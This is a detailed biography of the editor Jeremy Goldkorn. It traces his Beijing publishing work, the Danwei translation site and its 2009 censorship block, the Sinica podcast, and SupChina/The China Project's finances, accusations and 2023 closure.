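# Jeremy Goldkorn: a professional biography, from Danwei to Sinica and The China Project

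## Beijing magazines and Danwei, 1995–2015

Jeremy Goldkorn is a South African-born editor who lived in Beijing from 1995 to 2015 and has spent his career explaining China to English-language readers. He founded the website Danwei in 2003 and started the Sinica podcast with the writer and musician Kaiser Kuo in 2010. He was editor-in-chief of SupChina, a New York company that later became The China Project, from 2016 until it closed in 2023.

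### The magazines

Goldkorn grew up in Johannesburg and studied literature at the University of Cape Town. White South Africans of his age faced two years of compulsory military service, and from boyhood he planned to leave the country after getting his degree. Nelson Mandela's release from prison, on the day Goldkorn started university, changed the situation, but he still wanted to leave. He chose China after a trip to Malaysia, which has a large Chinese community. He told this story in *Jeremy Goldkorn on the difficulty of breaking into China's media industry*, an episode of The Rich Robinson Show, a podcast about business in Asia. He gave the interview long after these events, while he was at SupChina, so some details may be inexact.

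In 1995 foreign companies were returning to China after the 1989 crackdown, and almost all had to work through joint ventures with state-owned factories. The engineering group ABB had sent European managers who could barely communicate with their Chinese staff, so it hired English teachers. Goldkorn taught at an ABB factory on what was then the rural edge of Beijing, earning about 2,500 yuan a month, a few hundred dollars. He learned his Chinese during a year in a workers' dormitory, where he lived with migrant workers and no other foreigners.

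Goldkorn got into publishing by accident. After cycling from Pakistan through Xinjiang and Tibet to Nepal, he planned to go home, but he had to fetch his belongings from Beijing, where he ran into the American journalist Scott Savitt. Savitt had founded Beijing Scene in 1994. The China Books Review profile *Scott Savitt* describes it as China's first independent English-language newspaper. It was a weekly entertainment guide for foreigners, written in the brash style of an American alternative weekly, and its only competitors were official papers that recommended Peking opera. Goldkorn soon joined the management. He was managing editor from 1997 to 1999, according to the account of his career at The China Week, the newsletter he now edits.

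The state controlled the press in China, and Goldkorn calls Beijing Scene an illegal newspaper. He says that the police kept shutting it down but that nobody on the staff got into serious trouble. Chinese entrepreneurs worked in much the same way in the 1990s, going ahead without asking and apologising if somebody objected. The paper was free, so its income presumably came from advertisers.

The authorities decided on 14 April 2000 to close the paper, which then had a circulation of 20,000, according to a Reporters Without Borders protest circulated by IFEX (2000), a network of free-expression groups. Agence France-Presse linked the closure, which came after Goldkorn had left, to an article on the paper's website that officials considered biased.

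A foreigner who wanted more security could work under a Chinese publisher, and Goldkorn did that too. He founded Le Magazine, which became Time Out Beijing. He told The Rich Robinson Show that he had started a bilingual entertainment magazine as a hipper successor to Beijing Scene. That magazine, which a Chinese media group bought, was probably Le Magazine. He also edited Redegg, a Chinese-language technology magazine run by another Chinese group. Redegg borrowed its idea and half its name from the American magazine Red Herring.

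Internet companies had a more elaborate solution, the variable interest entity. Chinese law barred foreigners from owning a media or internet business, so foreign investors put their money into a Cayman Islands company, which signed contracts giving it control of a Chinese-owned firm that held the licence. Goldkorn described the device to show that even the largest companies in the industry bent the rules, so an entertainment weekly publishing without a permit was a minor example of a common practice.

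Goldkorn was briefly creative director of an internet venture that Silicon Valley investors had formed with the broadcaster Phoenix TV. He says it hired him on the day the NASDAQ crashed. He then became a partner in a Beijing design firm, Standards Group. He hoped advertising and design would suit him better than print, which needed a lot of capital and was hard to do legally. But making creative work for clients drove him "crazy", and he started a blog.

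### What Danwei did

The blog, Danwei, takes its name from the Chinese word for a work unit, the workplace that once organised much of urban life. It translated, summarised and commented on what China's own media published. Goldkorn has given several explanations of how it began. He told The Rich Robinson Show that he wanted to escape client work. He told Newstex (2009), a company that distributed blogs to subscribers, that he became enthusiastic about blogging during the SARS panic of 2003. The two accounts are compatible, and both date the start to 2003, which he remembers as the high point of his optimism about Chinese media. The newspaper Southern Weekly was publishing daring investigations, and a young woman's blog post about an encounter with a rock musician had just drawn national attention to blogging.

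Goldkorn credits much of Danwei's early success to timing. There was room in the market because American news organisations still had tiny bureaus in Beijing, much smaller than those they would build for the 2008 Olympics.

Danwei's staff and contributors read Chinese newspapers, magazines, official notices, blogs and forums, and picked out what English readers would otherwise miss. They translated or summarised each piece, then added context that the original took for granted, such as who the writer was, what dispute the piece belonged to and what the newspaper had left out. This context was often the most valuable part. In one post, the translator Bruce Humes discussed a *New York Times* report that not everyone was sharing in the boom in Korla, an oil town in Xinjiang. He compared it with the version in Cankao Xiaoxi, a state newspaper that reprints foreign news in Chinese, a comparison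 that required both languages. In an excerpt on China Digital Times's *danwei* page, he argued that a discreetly altered American article persuades Chinese readers better than home-made propaganda does.

In September 2012, Danwei reported on front-page coverage celebrating a flag-raising on China's first aircraft carrier, and warned that almost nothing else about the ship was certain. ChinaFile recommended this post on its page *Danwei*. Its list also includes an interview about the shutdown of the website Utopia and posts about an ecologist's open letter against a conservation bill, violence in hospitals, and new rules on online video.

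In July 2009, the Ministry of Health said that clinics should suspend the use of electric shocks on young people being treated for "internet addiction". *China: Suspension of Electroshock for "Net Addiction"* (Global Voices, 2009) gathered translated reactions from Chinese bloggers, most of whom were angry at the clinics. The lawyer Liu Xiaoyuan suspected that the clinics had never told parents how much pain the treatment caused, and argued that this violated the family's right to know.

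The commentator Chang Ping worried that the ministry had ended one treatment without giving up the idea that heavy internet use was a disease. He thought officials were only changing the standards for treating it and could bring the diagnosis back. Alice Liu of Danwei translated his article, and Global Voices then shared it on 28 July with a one-sentence summary in *China: "Internet addiction disorder" is a joke* (2009).

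English-language readers who had seen only the ministry's announcement would have taken it for a plain victory. By choosing to translate Chang Ping's article, Danwei gave them a Chinese critic's reason for doubt without having to make the criticism itself. The onward link also mattered, because other sites about China drew on Danwei's work, and its translations reached people who didn't read Danwei itself.

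### Who built it

PBS News Hour called Goldkorn the site's co-founder in *China Appears to Tighten Internet Access Around Tiananmen Anniversary* (2009), but this looks like a mistake. Newstex called him founder, editor-in-chief and publisher that same month, the *Wall Street Journal* called him the founder that autumn, and neither mentioned a partner. He did not produce the site alone for long, though.

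Joel Martinsen did more of the translating than anyone else named in accounts of the site. An American, he had studied Chinese at school and university and lived for three years in the north-eastern province of Jilin. Sinosplice's *Translator Interview* (2009) describes his translations as a staple of Danwei and reports a friend's remark that he never forgets anything he reads. He was a staff writer by August 2007 and became managing editor, according to Paper Republic's profile *Joel Martinsen*. He later translated *The Dark Forest*, the second volume of Liu Cixin's science-fiction trilogy. With Alice Xin Liu, almost certainly the Alice Liu of the Chang Ping post, he also translated a book of essays by the novelist and blogger Han Han. PBS spoke to another member of the team, a woman who used the name Xiao Mo and covered state-run and independent Chinese media for the site.

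Danwei next added video. In a summary of his career, Goldkorn dates Danwei TV from 2003 to 2014, but he told The Rich Robinson Show that he made the first films in late 2005 or early 2006. The later date is more plausible, since YouTube opened only in 2005. Most of the programmes were interviews. Social Media Today recommended one with the foul-mouthed blogger Wang Xiaofeng, who explained why independent bloggers resented the big portal Sina for arriving late and trying to take over. In later years the photographer and filmmaker Jonah Kessel made many of the site's videos and pictures.

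Goldkorn also made a documentary, *African Boots of Beijing* (2005), with an American friend, Luke Mines. The two produced, filmed and edited it themselves. It follows Afrika United, a team that had played in Beijing's amateur football leagues for ten years, and through the team, the city's growing African community.

Some of Danwei's humour came from borrowing the Communist Party's vocabulary. It called its public discussions "Plenary Session", the Party's term for a full meeting of its Central Committee. It called its annual list of the best websites about China the "Model Workers", after the honour the state gives to exemplary employees. Newcomers could also use the list as a guide to the China blogs, which had grown too numerous for them to sort through themselves.

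### The Great Firewall

Anything printed in Chinese newspapers had already passed censorship, so a site like Danwei that only translated and discussed it would seldom say anything forbidden. Goldkorn gave this reasoning to PBS News Hour in an article of 1 June 2009. He said he did not think much about censorship from day to day because commenting on the Chinese media did not require his writers to "cross many lines". He had chosen the approach partly for that reason, as he wanted to create something that could exist under the system.

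He was equally relaxed when the Berkeley writer Andrew Moss met him in a Beijing park that summer. Moss (2010), in *Behind The Great Firewall*, quotes him saying that he was no longer paranoid and that the internet allowed a very free intellectual life. To prove it, he shouted the name of Zhao Ziyang, the Party leader who fell from power in 1989 and whose name censors had banned from online searches, and nobody stopped him. Goldkorn also thought that the Party was worse at old-fashioned totalitarianism than Westerners believed, and that hardly anyone in China gave free speech a high priority.

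Within weeks the authorities had blocked his site with the Great Firewall, which stops internet users in mainland China from reaching many foreign-hosted sites. *China's Internet Paradox* (David Talbot, 2010) explains that the name covers several methods. Filters at internet service providers refuse connections to banned foreign sites and can block any address that contains a word from a growing list. Companies that host material inside China must censor it themselves.

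Officials can pressure the editor of a domestic site. In July 2009, two popular Chinese web channels went offline and came back only after certain articles had disappeared. Xiao Qiang of the University of California, Berkeley, guessed in the Associated Press article *Chinese Web sites close amid tightening controls* (2009) that the chief editors were being punished. Danwei, which PBS described as a Hong Kong site although Goldkorn ran it from Beijing, was filtered instead. The filter left the site intact, so readers abroad noticed nothing, but readers on the mainland needed a proxy server or similar software to open it.

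The date of the block takes some sorting out. In May 2007 two other blogs, China Herald and Shanghaiist, reported that Danwei had become unreachable. Global Voices repeated the news, and a reader replied that the site still loaded in the port city of Dalian. Whatever happened that spring was therefore patchy, and it seems to have passed, since Goldkorn would hardly have told PBS two years later that censorship seldom crossed his mind if most of mainland China could not open his site. (Martinsen had trouble in the same period. In August 2007 Global Voices, in *China: Literary review blog back*, announced that his separate blog on Chinese fiction had returned from behind the firewall at a new address.)

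The lasting block on Danwei began on 3 July 2009, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that China Herald's *Internet nanny tighter than ever* (2009) quoted that October. The Peking Duck, another Beijing-watching blog, ran a post in July welcoming Danwei to the club.

The cause is harder to establish. In a postscript, Moss placed the block among the many that followed the riots in Xinjiang. But Global Voices' *Stories about China from July, 2009* (2009) dates the start of the riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, to 5 July. If the *Journal* had its date right, Danwei was blocked two days before that. The general climate is a better explanation than any single event. The twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings had just passed, the sixtieth anniversary of the People's Republic was coming in October, and censors had shut thousands of sites since January. Nobody outside the censorship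 apparatus knows which post, if any, prompted the block. The Chinese blogging pioneer Isaac Mao told PBS that the government never explains such decisions.

Goldkorn told the *Journal* that censorship had been tighter in 2009 than in many previous years, and that most of the blocked sites were social networks such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which had carried anti-government texts or videos during the unrest. That explains the blocks on those sites better than the block on Danwei. On 6 October the *Guardian* published his column about the block under the headline "So, Comrade, tell me: why did you censor my website?"

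The episode weakens the theory of safety without quite refuting it. Danwei had relied on the theory for six years, and there is no report that anyone on the staff was in legal trouble. But a censor who approved an article in Chinese had not approved it in English, or alongside articles that its original editor would not have run with it. The atmosphere could also change while Danwei's method stayed the same. James Fallows of *The Atlantic* told PBS that the vagueness of the controls made them more effective because no one could learn where the line was, whereas Goldkorn had believed that he knew roughly where it was.

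### Research, the sale and the move to America

Translation brought Danwei readers and a reputation, but Goldkorn told The Rich Robinson Show that research for companies "pulled in money". The firm began selling research and media services to companies, universities and financial institutions in 2006, three years before the lasting block on its website, so the business did not start as a response to censorship. It turned out to be well protected from censorship, however, because clients can receive reports by email, while a website that loses its mainland readers is worth less to advertisers there.

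Danwei (2012) wrote on its site that its analysts followed state and commercial media, social media and official statements, and did primary research, to help clients make decisions about investments, brands and strategy. The analysts did the same kind of daily reading as the blog, but to answer a particular client's question. The public site meanwhile carried notices for its supporters: the travel company WildChina, the language-learning service Popup Chinese, and the Asia Society's environmental project China Green. Danwei also sold recruitment advertising on a separate site, DanweiJobs, and ran a social project, Great Wall Fresh, that helped farmers near the Wall take bookings from hikers.

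In June 2011, after a short break, Danwei moved from Danwei.org to Danwei.com and relaunched as a web magazine, with original writing, photography and audio as well as translation. The first issue was about Chinese musical instruments, according to CASLS's *Danwei* (2011), a notice from a language-teaching centre at the University of Oregon. The archive of the daily blog stayed online.

Danwei also worked as an affiliate of the Australian Centre on China in the World, a research institute at the Australian National University in Canberra. Goldkorn co-edited the centre's annual *China Story Yearbook* with Geremie R. Barmé and Linda Jaivin, as Carter notes in *A Q&A with Jeremy Goldkorn*. The old blog's reputation helped with this kind of work. THINK Global School's speaker biography, *Jeremy Goldkorn*, quotes the *London Review of Books* on the blog's range of sources and opinions, which no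 mainstream news organisation could match.

The *Financial Times* bought the company in February 2013 and described it in a press release as a "Chinese research service", which was a fair description of what the newspaper was buying. By May, Danwei had removed the notices for WildChina, Popup Chinese and China Green from its sidebar, and the offer of custom research was at the top.

Under its new owner, the firm interviewed experts and consumers in person and by phone, used software to monitor news and social media, and did desk research. It worked alongside China Confidential, another *Financial Times* research service, and produced custom publications about China for clients. Danwei was still publishing public posts in October 2013, when it explained new rules in Guangzhou that banned the chengguan, the city officers who police street trading, from swearing at people or threatening them.

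Goldkorn left China in 2015 after twenty years and settled in Nashville, Tennessee, according to his ChinaFile biography. He has worked remotely since.

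## The Sinica podcast and SupChina, later The China Project

### Starting the podcast

Goldkorn was still running Danwei when he and Kaiser Kuo started Sinica, a current-affairs podcast about China, in Beijing in the spring of 2010. They had been friends for years, and the idea came up over beers when they compared the podcasts they listened to and realised that none were about China. Kuo told this story to Di Benedetto (2020) in *A conversation with Kaiser Kuo (Sinica, SupChina)*, but could not remember which of them had suggested the podcast.

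Kuo and Goldkorn had no studio, but a graduate student they knew, David Lancashire, did. His company, Popup Chinese, taught Chinese through podcasts of recorded dialogues. Lancashire hoped that a show about Chinese current affairs might bring him paying students, and Kuo and Goldkorn wanted his students as listeners. Popup Chinese recorded, edited and hosted the show, according to *Sinica Podcast Series on Google and China*, a Sinocism post by the first guest, Bill Bishop.

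On 1 April 2010 the three men discussed Google's withdrawal of its search engine from China. Later that year Kuo became international spokesman for Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine and previously Google's main rival there. He held this paid job at one of China's largest internet companies for six years, while co-hosting the independent podcast in his spare time.

Kuo describes starting the podcast as a joint decision and calls Goldkorn the co-founder. He had little reason to share the credit if he had started it alone. Early notices, however, gave Kuo most of the credit. Bishop wrote that Kuo had launched the series, and *Sinica Chinese Podcast*, an announcement on a forum for learners of Chinese, listed Kuo as the host and Goldkorn and Bishop as guests.

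Kuo, whose parents came from China, grew up in upstate New York and co-founded the heavy metal band Tang Dynasty in Beijing in 1989. He later worked as a technology journalist and in corporate communications. Goldkorn had spent seven years reading the Chinese press for Danwei. Both knew many of the journalists, bloggers and analysts in Beijing, which helped greatly because the show had no budget for guests.

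The format was loose. Kuo and usually Goldkorn talked to one or two guests about a particular topic. At first they covered the week's news. In *It Is Not Always Just About High-Level Politics*, a 2018 Asia Society interview, Kuo told Luchsinger that they gradually moved to subjects people would still want to hear about months or years later. They began to invite economists, academics and authors as well as journalists. They preferred guests who had just published something, had some influence on policy, and knew China and its language well. Guests also recommended something they had recently enjoyed, on any subject, which Kuo thought made them more approachable.

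ChinaFile's *Sinica Podcast* lists guests from *The Economist*, the *New York Times*, the *New Yorker* and the Chinese publication Caixin. Kuo recommended that newcomers listen to the interviews with the diplomat Chas Freeman, on US-China relations, and with Sidney Rittenberg, who had known Mao. He also suggested an episode about Chinese adoptees, to show that the podcast covered more than high politics. By late 2018 Sinica had published nearly 400 episodes.

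### Two views of what is wrong with China coverage

Kuo interviewed his co-host in Sinica Podcast's *The world according to Jeremy Goldkorn*, an episode recorded in New York after Goldkorn had left China. He asked why Goldkorn had spent almost his whole working life covering the country for English-language readers. Goldkorn replied that China was very interesting and that European and American media had never covered it well. He did not blame the journalists and scholars, some of whom he thought did great work, but he thought there was too little coverage. He said people knew about every city block in Manhattan, while nothing at all existed in English about vast parts of China.

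The comparison is a little unfair, because Manhattan is full of publishers and of people who write about it in English. A Brazilian or an Indonesian could make the same complaint. But the comparison fits Goldkorn's career well. If the problem is too little information in English, Danwei's translations were an obvious remedy.

Kuo has a different explanation. He told Di Benedetto that American reporting on China could be accurate and still leave readers with an unrealistic picture, because journalists write about what is out of the ordinary. Americans can read about everything going wrong in the United States without expecting street fighting outside their windows because they know what ordinary life there is like, but few of them know what it is like in China. Kuo wants them to develop "cognitive empathy", meaning that they learn enough about another country's history and values to understand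 how the world looks from there. More reporting would help with the shortage Goldkorn described, but it would not solve the problem Kuo described if the extra stories were also about repression and scandal.

Kuo was still fairly encouraged by the state of the profession when he spoke to Luchsinger. More reporters spoke Chinese, and a younger generation, less affected by the events of 1989, was writing about ordinary people's daily lives.

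Goldkorn also said that many of the jobs Westerners used to get in Beijing had gone, because young Chinese people were now more talented and better qualified than those Westerners and understood China better. As a South African, he had once been annoyed by Americans who treated their own country as the standard for what was normal. He thought Chinese people were very similar, since both saw only their own country and "the other big one".

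### Sinica changes hands

Kuo left Baidu in April 2016 and moved back to the United States. An American start-up had acquired Sinica, and he could now work on it full time, according to Holmes Report's *Baidu's Kaiser Kuo Steps Down And Returns To US*. The start-up, SupChina, launched its website that June.

SupChina built a podcast network around Sinica that had seven shows by 2019 and ten by 2021. In the year before October 2021, the network released 252 episodes, which listeners downloaded more than 2.1 million times. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's Center for East Asian Studies reported in *CEAS Helps Sinica Bring “More Light and Less Heat” to Conversations* (2024) that Sinica averaged one million listeners a year over six years. That figure probably counts downloads, in which case Sinica accounted for about half of the network's total.

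It is unclear exactly when Goldkorn stopped being a regular co-host. SupChina still called him a co-host in its 2021 investor material, and the show's standard description named both men as hosts until the end. But The China Project's *Live from New York* (2023), the notice for an episode recorded that autumn, says that Goldkorn "joins Kaiser as co-host", which would hardly have been worth mentioning if he had been there every week, so he had probably cut back by then. The formal break came when the company closed in November 2023.

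Kuo revived the show on 15 February 2024. His first guest was Goldkorn, described as the "former co-host" in the notes to Sinica Podcast's *Sinica comes roaring back in the Year of the Dragon*. They discussed the Beijing they had known, why China's period of liberalisation ended, and how their approaches to the country differed. In *And I’m back! Miss me?*, Kuo told readers that Goldkorn would return occasionally but not be a regular, and that he was thinking about a life beyond China-focused media.

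Kuo had doubted that he could continue alone because he thought he had no entrepreneurial spirit. The Wisconsin center offered to sponsor the podcast, initially for at least a year. Kuo moved it to the newsletter platform Substack, where episodes are free and subscribers pay for extras. According to the published *Transcript* of an early 2025 episode, these included full transcripts, Kuo's essays and columns by other writers. Goldkorn was the guest on that episode too, and he and Kuo discussed whether American opinion of China was changing. In autumn 2025 Sinica Podcast introduced a new co-host, Tianyu Fang.

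### Who founded SupChina

SupChina's own documents name only one founder, Anla Cheng, though Goldkorn is often described as a co-founder. Cheng had worked at Goldman Sachs and Citi and managed Asian investments before she set up the company. SupChina (2016) announced its launch on 13 June, calling her "founder and CEO" and saying that Kuo and Goldkorn had "joined". Seven years later, Cheng signed The China Project's closing notice, *Some sad news*, as founder and chair of the board, and Goldkorn signed it as editor-in-chief.

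Cheng held 78 per cent of the votes in SupChina, according to the company's *Offering Memorandum* (2021), a disclosure for prospective shareholders. The memorandum named her and the chief operating officer, Bob Guterma, as the two people on whom the company depended. Goldkorn was not among the executive officers or directors, but the memorandum listed him first when explaining why the journalism was good.

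Goldkorn himself does not claim to be a co-founder. In The China Week's *Why subscribe?* he calls himself "founding editor-in-chief" from 2016. However, Amedeo Tumolillo, who had come from the *New York Times*, was editor-in-chief at the launch. If Goldkorn took over in 2016, Tumolillo kept the title for no more than about six months. The description is fair in a looser sense, because Goldkorn was the editor for nearly all of the publication's life.

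The two founding dates are also compatible. Semafor's *A former employee’s complaint prompts Republican calls to investigate The China Project* gives 2015, when Cheng set up the company in Delaware. (The memorandum gives 31 August, while the notes to its accounts give 22 June.) The company usually counted from 2016, when it began publishing.

Cheng's reasons for starting SupChina overlapped with Goldkorn's. In *Anla Cheng SupChina*, a 2019 interview with LEADERS, she said that American schools taught very little about China and that coverage of the country was skewed, partly because China had banned many of the main foreign media companies. She wanted to give Americans a fuller view, and thought they did not realise how capitalist the country was.

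### The editor's daily work

SupChina started as a digest. Its staff chose the main China news from more than 150 sources and sent it out in a newsletter, alongside a website and apps. Danwei had done something similar, but had worked mainly from Chinese sources.

By 2022 paying subscribers received a newsletter called Access, which opened with a note from Goldkorn. *Editor's note for Wednesday, August 10, 2022* (Goldkorn, 2022) discussed a new Chinese government white paper on Taiwan. Goldkorn began with an old Soviet joke that the future is certain and only the past is unpredictable. He then quoted the white paper's claim that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times, followed by a passage by Gerrit van der Wees, a former Dutch diplomat. Van der Wees cited a 1937 interview in which Mao promised the Koreans help in their struggle for independence and said the same applied to Taiwan.

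This was Danwei's method on a small scale. The rest of the note directed readers to other material, much of it the company's own. One item was a video interview with Taylor Fravel of MIT, who thought that Xi Jinping had more military options than his predecessors, including a blockade. Another was an article by John Culver, a CIA veteran who had just been on Sinica. After a list of events, the note ended with a Chinese "word of the day", the word for white paper.

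Some notes were much shorter. In *Editor's Note for Wednesday, July 27, 2022*, Goldkorn (2022) told subscribers there would be no newsletter the next day because of a company meeting, and asked for suggestions about editorial plans for the rest of the year.

He also reported news for The China Project. In the summer of 2023 he covered the disappearance and dismissal of Foreign Minister Qin Gang, signs of a purge in the army's Rocket Force, and a visit to Xinjiang in which Xi told officials to persist with harsh policies towards the Uyghurs.

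In April 2023 Goldkorn gave a radio interview about China's draft rules for AI chatbots, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published on 11 April. The draft required AI-generated content to embody "Core Socialist Values" and prohibited incitement to overturn the socialist system (Zhang 2023, *China's New AI Regulations*). That summer he wrote about draft rules in Beijing that would stop AI from prescribing drugs without human supervision.

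### From a digest to conferences and data

SupChina soon added its own reporting. In the year before October 2021 it published 2,098 articles by 127 authors, with only about a dozen employees. It also sold subscriptions and held conferences, the first in late 2017. It later ran two large ones a year, NEXTChina and a women's conference. In August 2020 it gave up its New York office, and everyone then worked remotely.

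SupChina planned to use free articles and podcasts to attract a large audience, persuade some of those people to subscribe or attend events, and sell more expensive services to their employers. It offered many more products than Danwei had.

One of these was a consulting marketplace, SupChina Direct. In an example from the accounts, a British consumer-goods company wants a marketing agency in China. SupChina would find and vet agencies, and if the client hired one, it would invoice the client, pay the agency and keep about 15 per cent. Another was ChinaEDGE, a database of Chinese companies, industries and executives and the connections between them. SupChina was testing it in October 2021 and described it as launched in July 2022, yet the closing notice of November 2023 said the company had "just launched" Edge and expected it to increase revenue dramatically. The notice presumably meant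 a new version, but either way the database had not become a large source of income by then.

### The share offering of 2021

In October 2021 SupChina tried to raise money through equity crowdfunding, by selling small amounts of its shares to the public online, and filed disclosures with the US securities regulator. The minimum investment was $1,000, and the shares carried almost no voting rights. Investors also received gifts. Those who invested $500,000 or more, the "Great Wall" level, would get 28 VIP tickets to the conferences and an annual lunch with the editorial team for up to 100 people.

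SupChina's *Investor Presentation* (2021) gave annualised revenue of $900,000, $6 million raised to date and 13 employees. The company wanted to raise another $5 million at a valuation of $45 million before the new money. These figures come from a document meant to attract investors, and the $900,000 was projected from the company's pace at the time, not earned over a full year.

The financial statements filed with the offering showed total income of $531,220 in 2020, up from $503,288 in 2019. The company had a net loss of $1,595,499 in 2020 and $1,613,481 the year before, or about three dollars for every dollar it took in. The 2020 loss would have been larger if the government had not forgiven a pandemic loan of $172,686. The auditor expressed substantial doubt that the company could stay in business.

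SupChina told investors that its total revenue had grown by more than 50 per cent a year over the previous two years. The accounts show growth of less than 6 per cent between 2019 and 2020. The pandemic partly explains the slow growth, because events, the largest source of income, had moved online. They still brought in $246,528 in 2020, almost half the total. Subscriptions brought in just under $100,000 and were growing, but operating expenses exceeded $2.1 million. In its presentation, SupChina also advertised 500 per cent growth in 2021 for its marketplace, which had earned only $28,776 the year before.

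Cheng had paid for much of this. By the end of 2020 the company had borrowed $4.68 million through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and $2.93 million of that came from her and her investment firm. The company then had about $300,000 in cash. By the time of the offering it was spending roughly $120,000 a month more than it took in.

The valuation is hard to justify from these accounts. The $45 million figure was 50 times SupChina's annualised revenue and about 85 times its 2020 income. Management had set the price and acknowledged in the memorandum that no independent party had validated it. Holders of the existing notes could convert them at valuations of no more than $15 million, a third of the valuation offered to the public.

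The presentation also compared SupChina with competitors to show that it was the larger and more complete business. But it estimated that Sinocism, the newsletter written by Bill Bishop, Sinica's first guest, earned about $750,000 a year with one employee and no outside investment. That was almost as much as SupChina expected to earn with 13 people.

Some of SupChina's marketing conflicted with its journalism. On the web page for its offering, *The Omni-Platform Covering China Without Fear or Favor*, SupChina also promised to answer questions about the country "without painting China in a negative light", but no news organisation can promise both. Goldkorn's note on the Taiwan white paper, written less than a year later, suggests that he did not follow the second promise when editing the newsletter.

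### A more serious name

SupChina became The China Project on 1 September 2022. In its announcement that July, The China Project (2022) said it had outgrown a name chosen for a single newsletter. It now had six newsletters, ten podcasts, conferences, a database and a consulting business, and it produced documentaries, as well as policy papers for members of congressional committees. The company also said the old name no longer conveyed the seriousness of its subject or the quality of its work. It cited the trade war, the pandemic and the war in Europe since 2016, and said China's leadership had turned out to be more ideological than many people had assumed.

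The archive should be read with care because the site later replaced "SupChina" with "The China Project" in many places. The announcement of the name change now opens by saying that The China Project is changing its name to The China Project. The site's *Google China and the pullout* (2017) describes Sinica's first episode as reappearing on "The China Project" almost five years before anyone used that name. Documents filed with the securities regulator in 2021 still have the original wording.

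The announcement also said that the company's staff included Chinese citizens, members of the Chinese diaspora and foreigners who had lived in China, but that the company did not seek to represent China and was neither for nor against it.

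## Accusations from Washington and Beijing, and the closure of 2023

The China Project's claim to be neither for nor against China did not satisfy hard-liners in China or the United States. In 2022 Chinese officials and state media accused the company of serving the United States, while two American legislators wanted it to register as an agent of China. It closed in 2023, and its managers put much of the blame on these accusations.

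### What makes a foreign agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is a disclosure law that Congress passed in 1938 out of concern about Nazi propaganda. It applies to anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. The principal can be a government, a political party, a company or a private person abroad. The agent must register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, the work and the money involved. Semafor noted that registration is not a ban, but called it a "scarlet letter" that also brings a lot of paperwork.

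The act exempts American news organisations that do ordinary journalism, even if they sell advertising to foreigners. To qualify, a publisher must be at least 80 per cent American-owned and have American officers and directors, and no foreign principal may finance it, direct it or decide its policies.

A company does not become a foreign agent because an investor has Chinese connections, because its founder would like to be well regarded in Beijing, or because its editors think the two countries should keep talking. Somebody abroad has to ask for the work or direct it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in 2022 against the casino developer Stephen Wynn, is an example of such a case. The department wanted a court to make Wynn register, and alleged that he had acted for two foreign principals, the Chinese government and one of its senior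 security officials. (The courts dismissed the suit because any such relationship had already ended.)

### Beijing's accusations

Chinese censors blocked SupChina's website in July 2018, two years after its launch. Goldkorn gave this date in The China Project's *A response to baseless allegations*, his reply to the American accusations of October 2022. He attributed the block to the site's criticism of the Chinese government, which is plausible, though he cited no official explanation. (He also dated the blocking of Danwei to 2007, the year of its first, patchy trouble, and not to 2009.)

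SupChina still had some presence on the Chinese internet through the social media app WeChat. It registered an account there in April 2018 and posted articles almost every week that year and the next, according to *West-backed anti-China organization exploits Ukraine crisis to further antagonistic agenda and division* (2022), a hostile article in Global Times. The nationalist newspaper, which the Communist Party owns, published the article on 3 March, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine.

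The newspaper attacked a SupChina article on sexist comments that Chinese men had posted about Ukrainian refugees. It did not deny that men had written such comments, and it mentioned that the internet regulator had punished some of them, but it complained that SupChina had ignored the friendlier attitude of most Chinese people. It made much the same objection to older WeChat posts about cheating in marathons and about street cleaners in Nanjing whose employer asked them to wear tracking watches. It also complained about a map of China that left out Taiwan.

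Global Times based its claim that SupChina was "West-backed" on the company's associations. One of SupChina's partners, the China Africa Project, had received money from the Ford Foundation, which the newspaper linked to the CIA. Goldkorn had also appeared in a public discussion in 2020 with Robert Spalding, a retired US Air Force general at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Neither connection involved American government money for SupChina or instructions to its editors.

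Goldkorn wrote that the Cyberspace Administration of China went further that year, accusing the company of working for the US government and helping independence activists from Xinjiang, Taiwan and Hong Kong, with money from George Soros and the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds. Dozens of state and Party outlets repeated versions of the story. Goldkorn had reason to emphasise these attacks, since they were his best answer to the accusations from Washington, but the Global Times article confirms the outline of his account.

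Opinion in the Chinese state media varied. Semafor found that Zichen Wang, then a reporter at the state news agency Xinhua, had encouraged people to contribute to SupChina's crowdfunding campaign because he saw the company as a sort of middle ground.

### Shannon Van Sant's complaint

The American accusations came from Shannon Van Sant, a former employee of SupChina. She had worked for ABC and NBC before she moved to Beijing in 2006 to host a documentary programme on China Central Television, the state broadcaster. She later made documentaries for PBS, became increasingly worried about China and returned to the United States in 2017. SupChina hired her as business editor in April 2020 and fired her on 15 June.

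On 21 October 2022, Van Sant's lawyers at the non-profit firm Whistleblower Aid sent her 11-page sworn declaration to Congress, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They argued that there was a "reasonable belief" that the company was an agent of China. Van Sant alleged that it had fired her for being out of "alignment" with its bias towards the Communist Party, according to Lenczycki (2022) in *U.S. Media Outlet Has Extensive Partnerships*, an investigation for the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation. The company said she had performed poorly and refused to do the work it had hired her for. Neither side has published enough to settle the matter.

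Van Sant alleged that she had clashed with her editors because she wanted to write more about human rights abuses. Goldkorn replied that her job was to cover business, that other writers were covering human rights, and that the company had let her write about the subject anyway. During her short time there, the company also published an article about preserving Uyghur culture "amid cultural genocide". Goldkorn cited messages in which Bob Guterma, then the chief operating officer, encouraged her idea for a tracker of disinformation about Xinjiang, so long as it did not displace her main work. In both accounts, managers wanted a business editor to concentrate on business, and the disagreement is about their motive.

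Van Sant was also suspicious because of a 2018 interview in which Cheng told the *South China Morning Post* that people might be misreading China's motives, and gave Xinjiang as one example. Van Sant claimed that Goldkorn had said SupChina started its regular Xinjiang column only to counter the controversy over that interview. If he did say so, it reflects badly on the founder's judgement. But the column increased SupChina's coverage of Xinjiang, which a publisher taking orders from Beijing would be unlikely to do.

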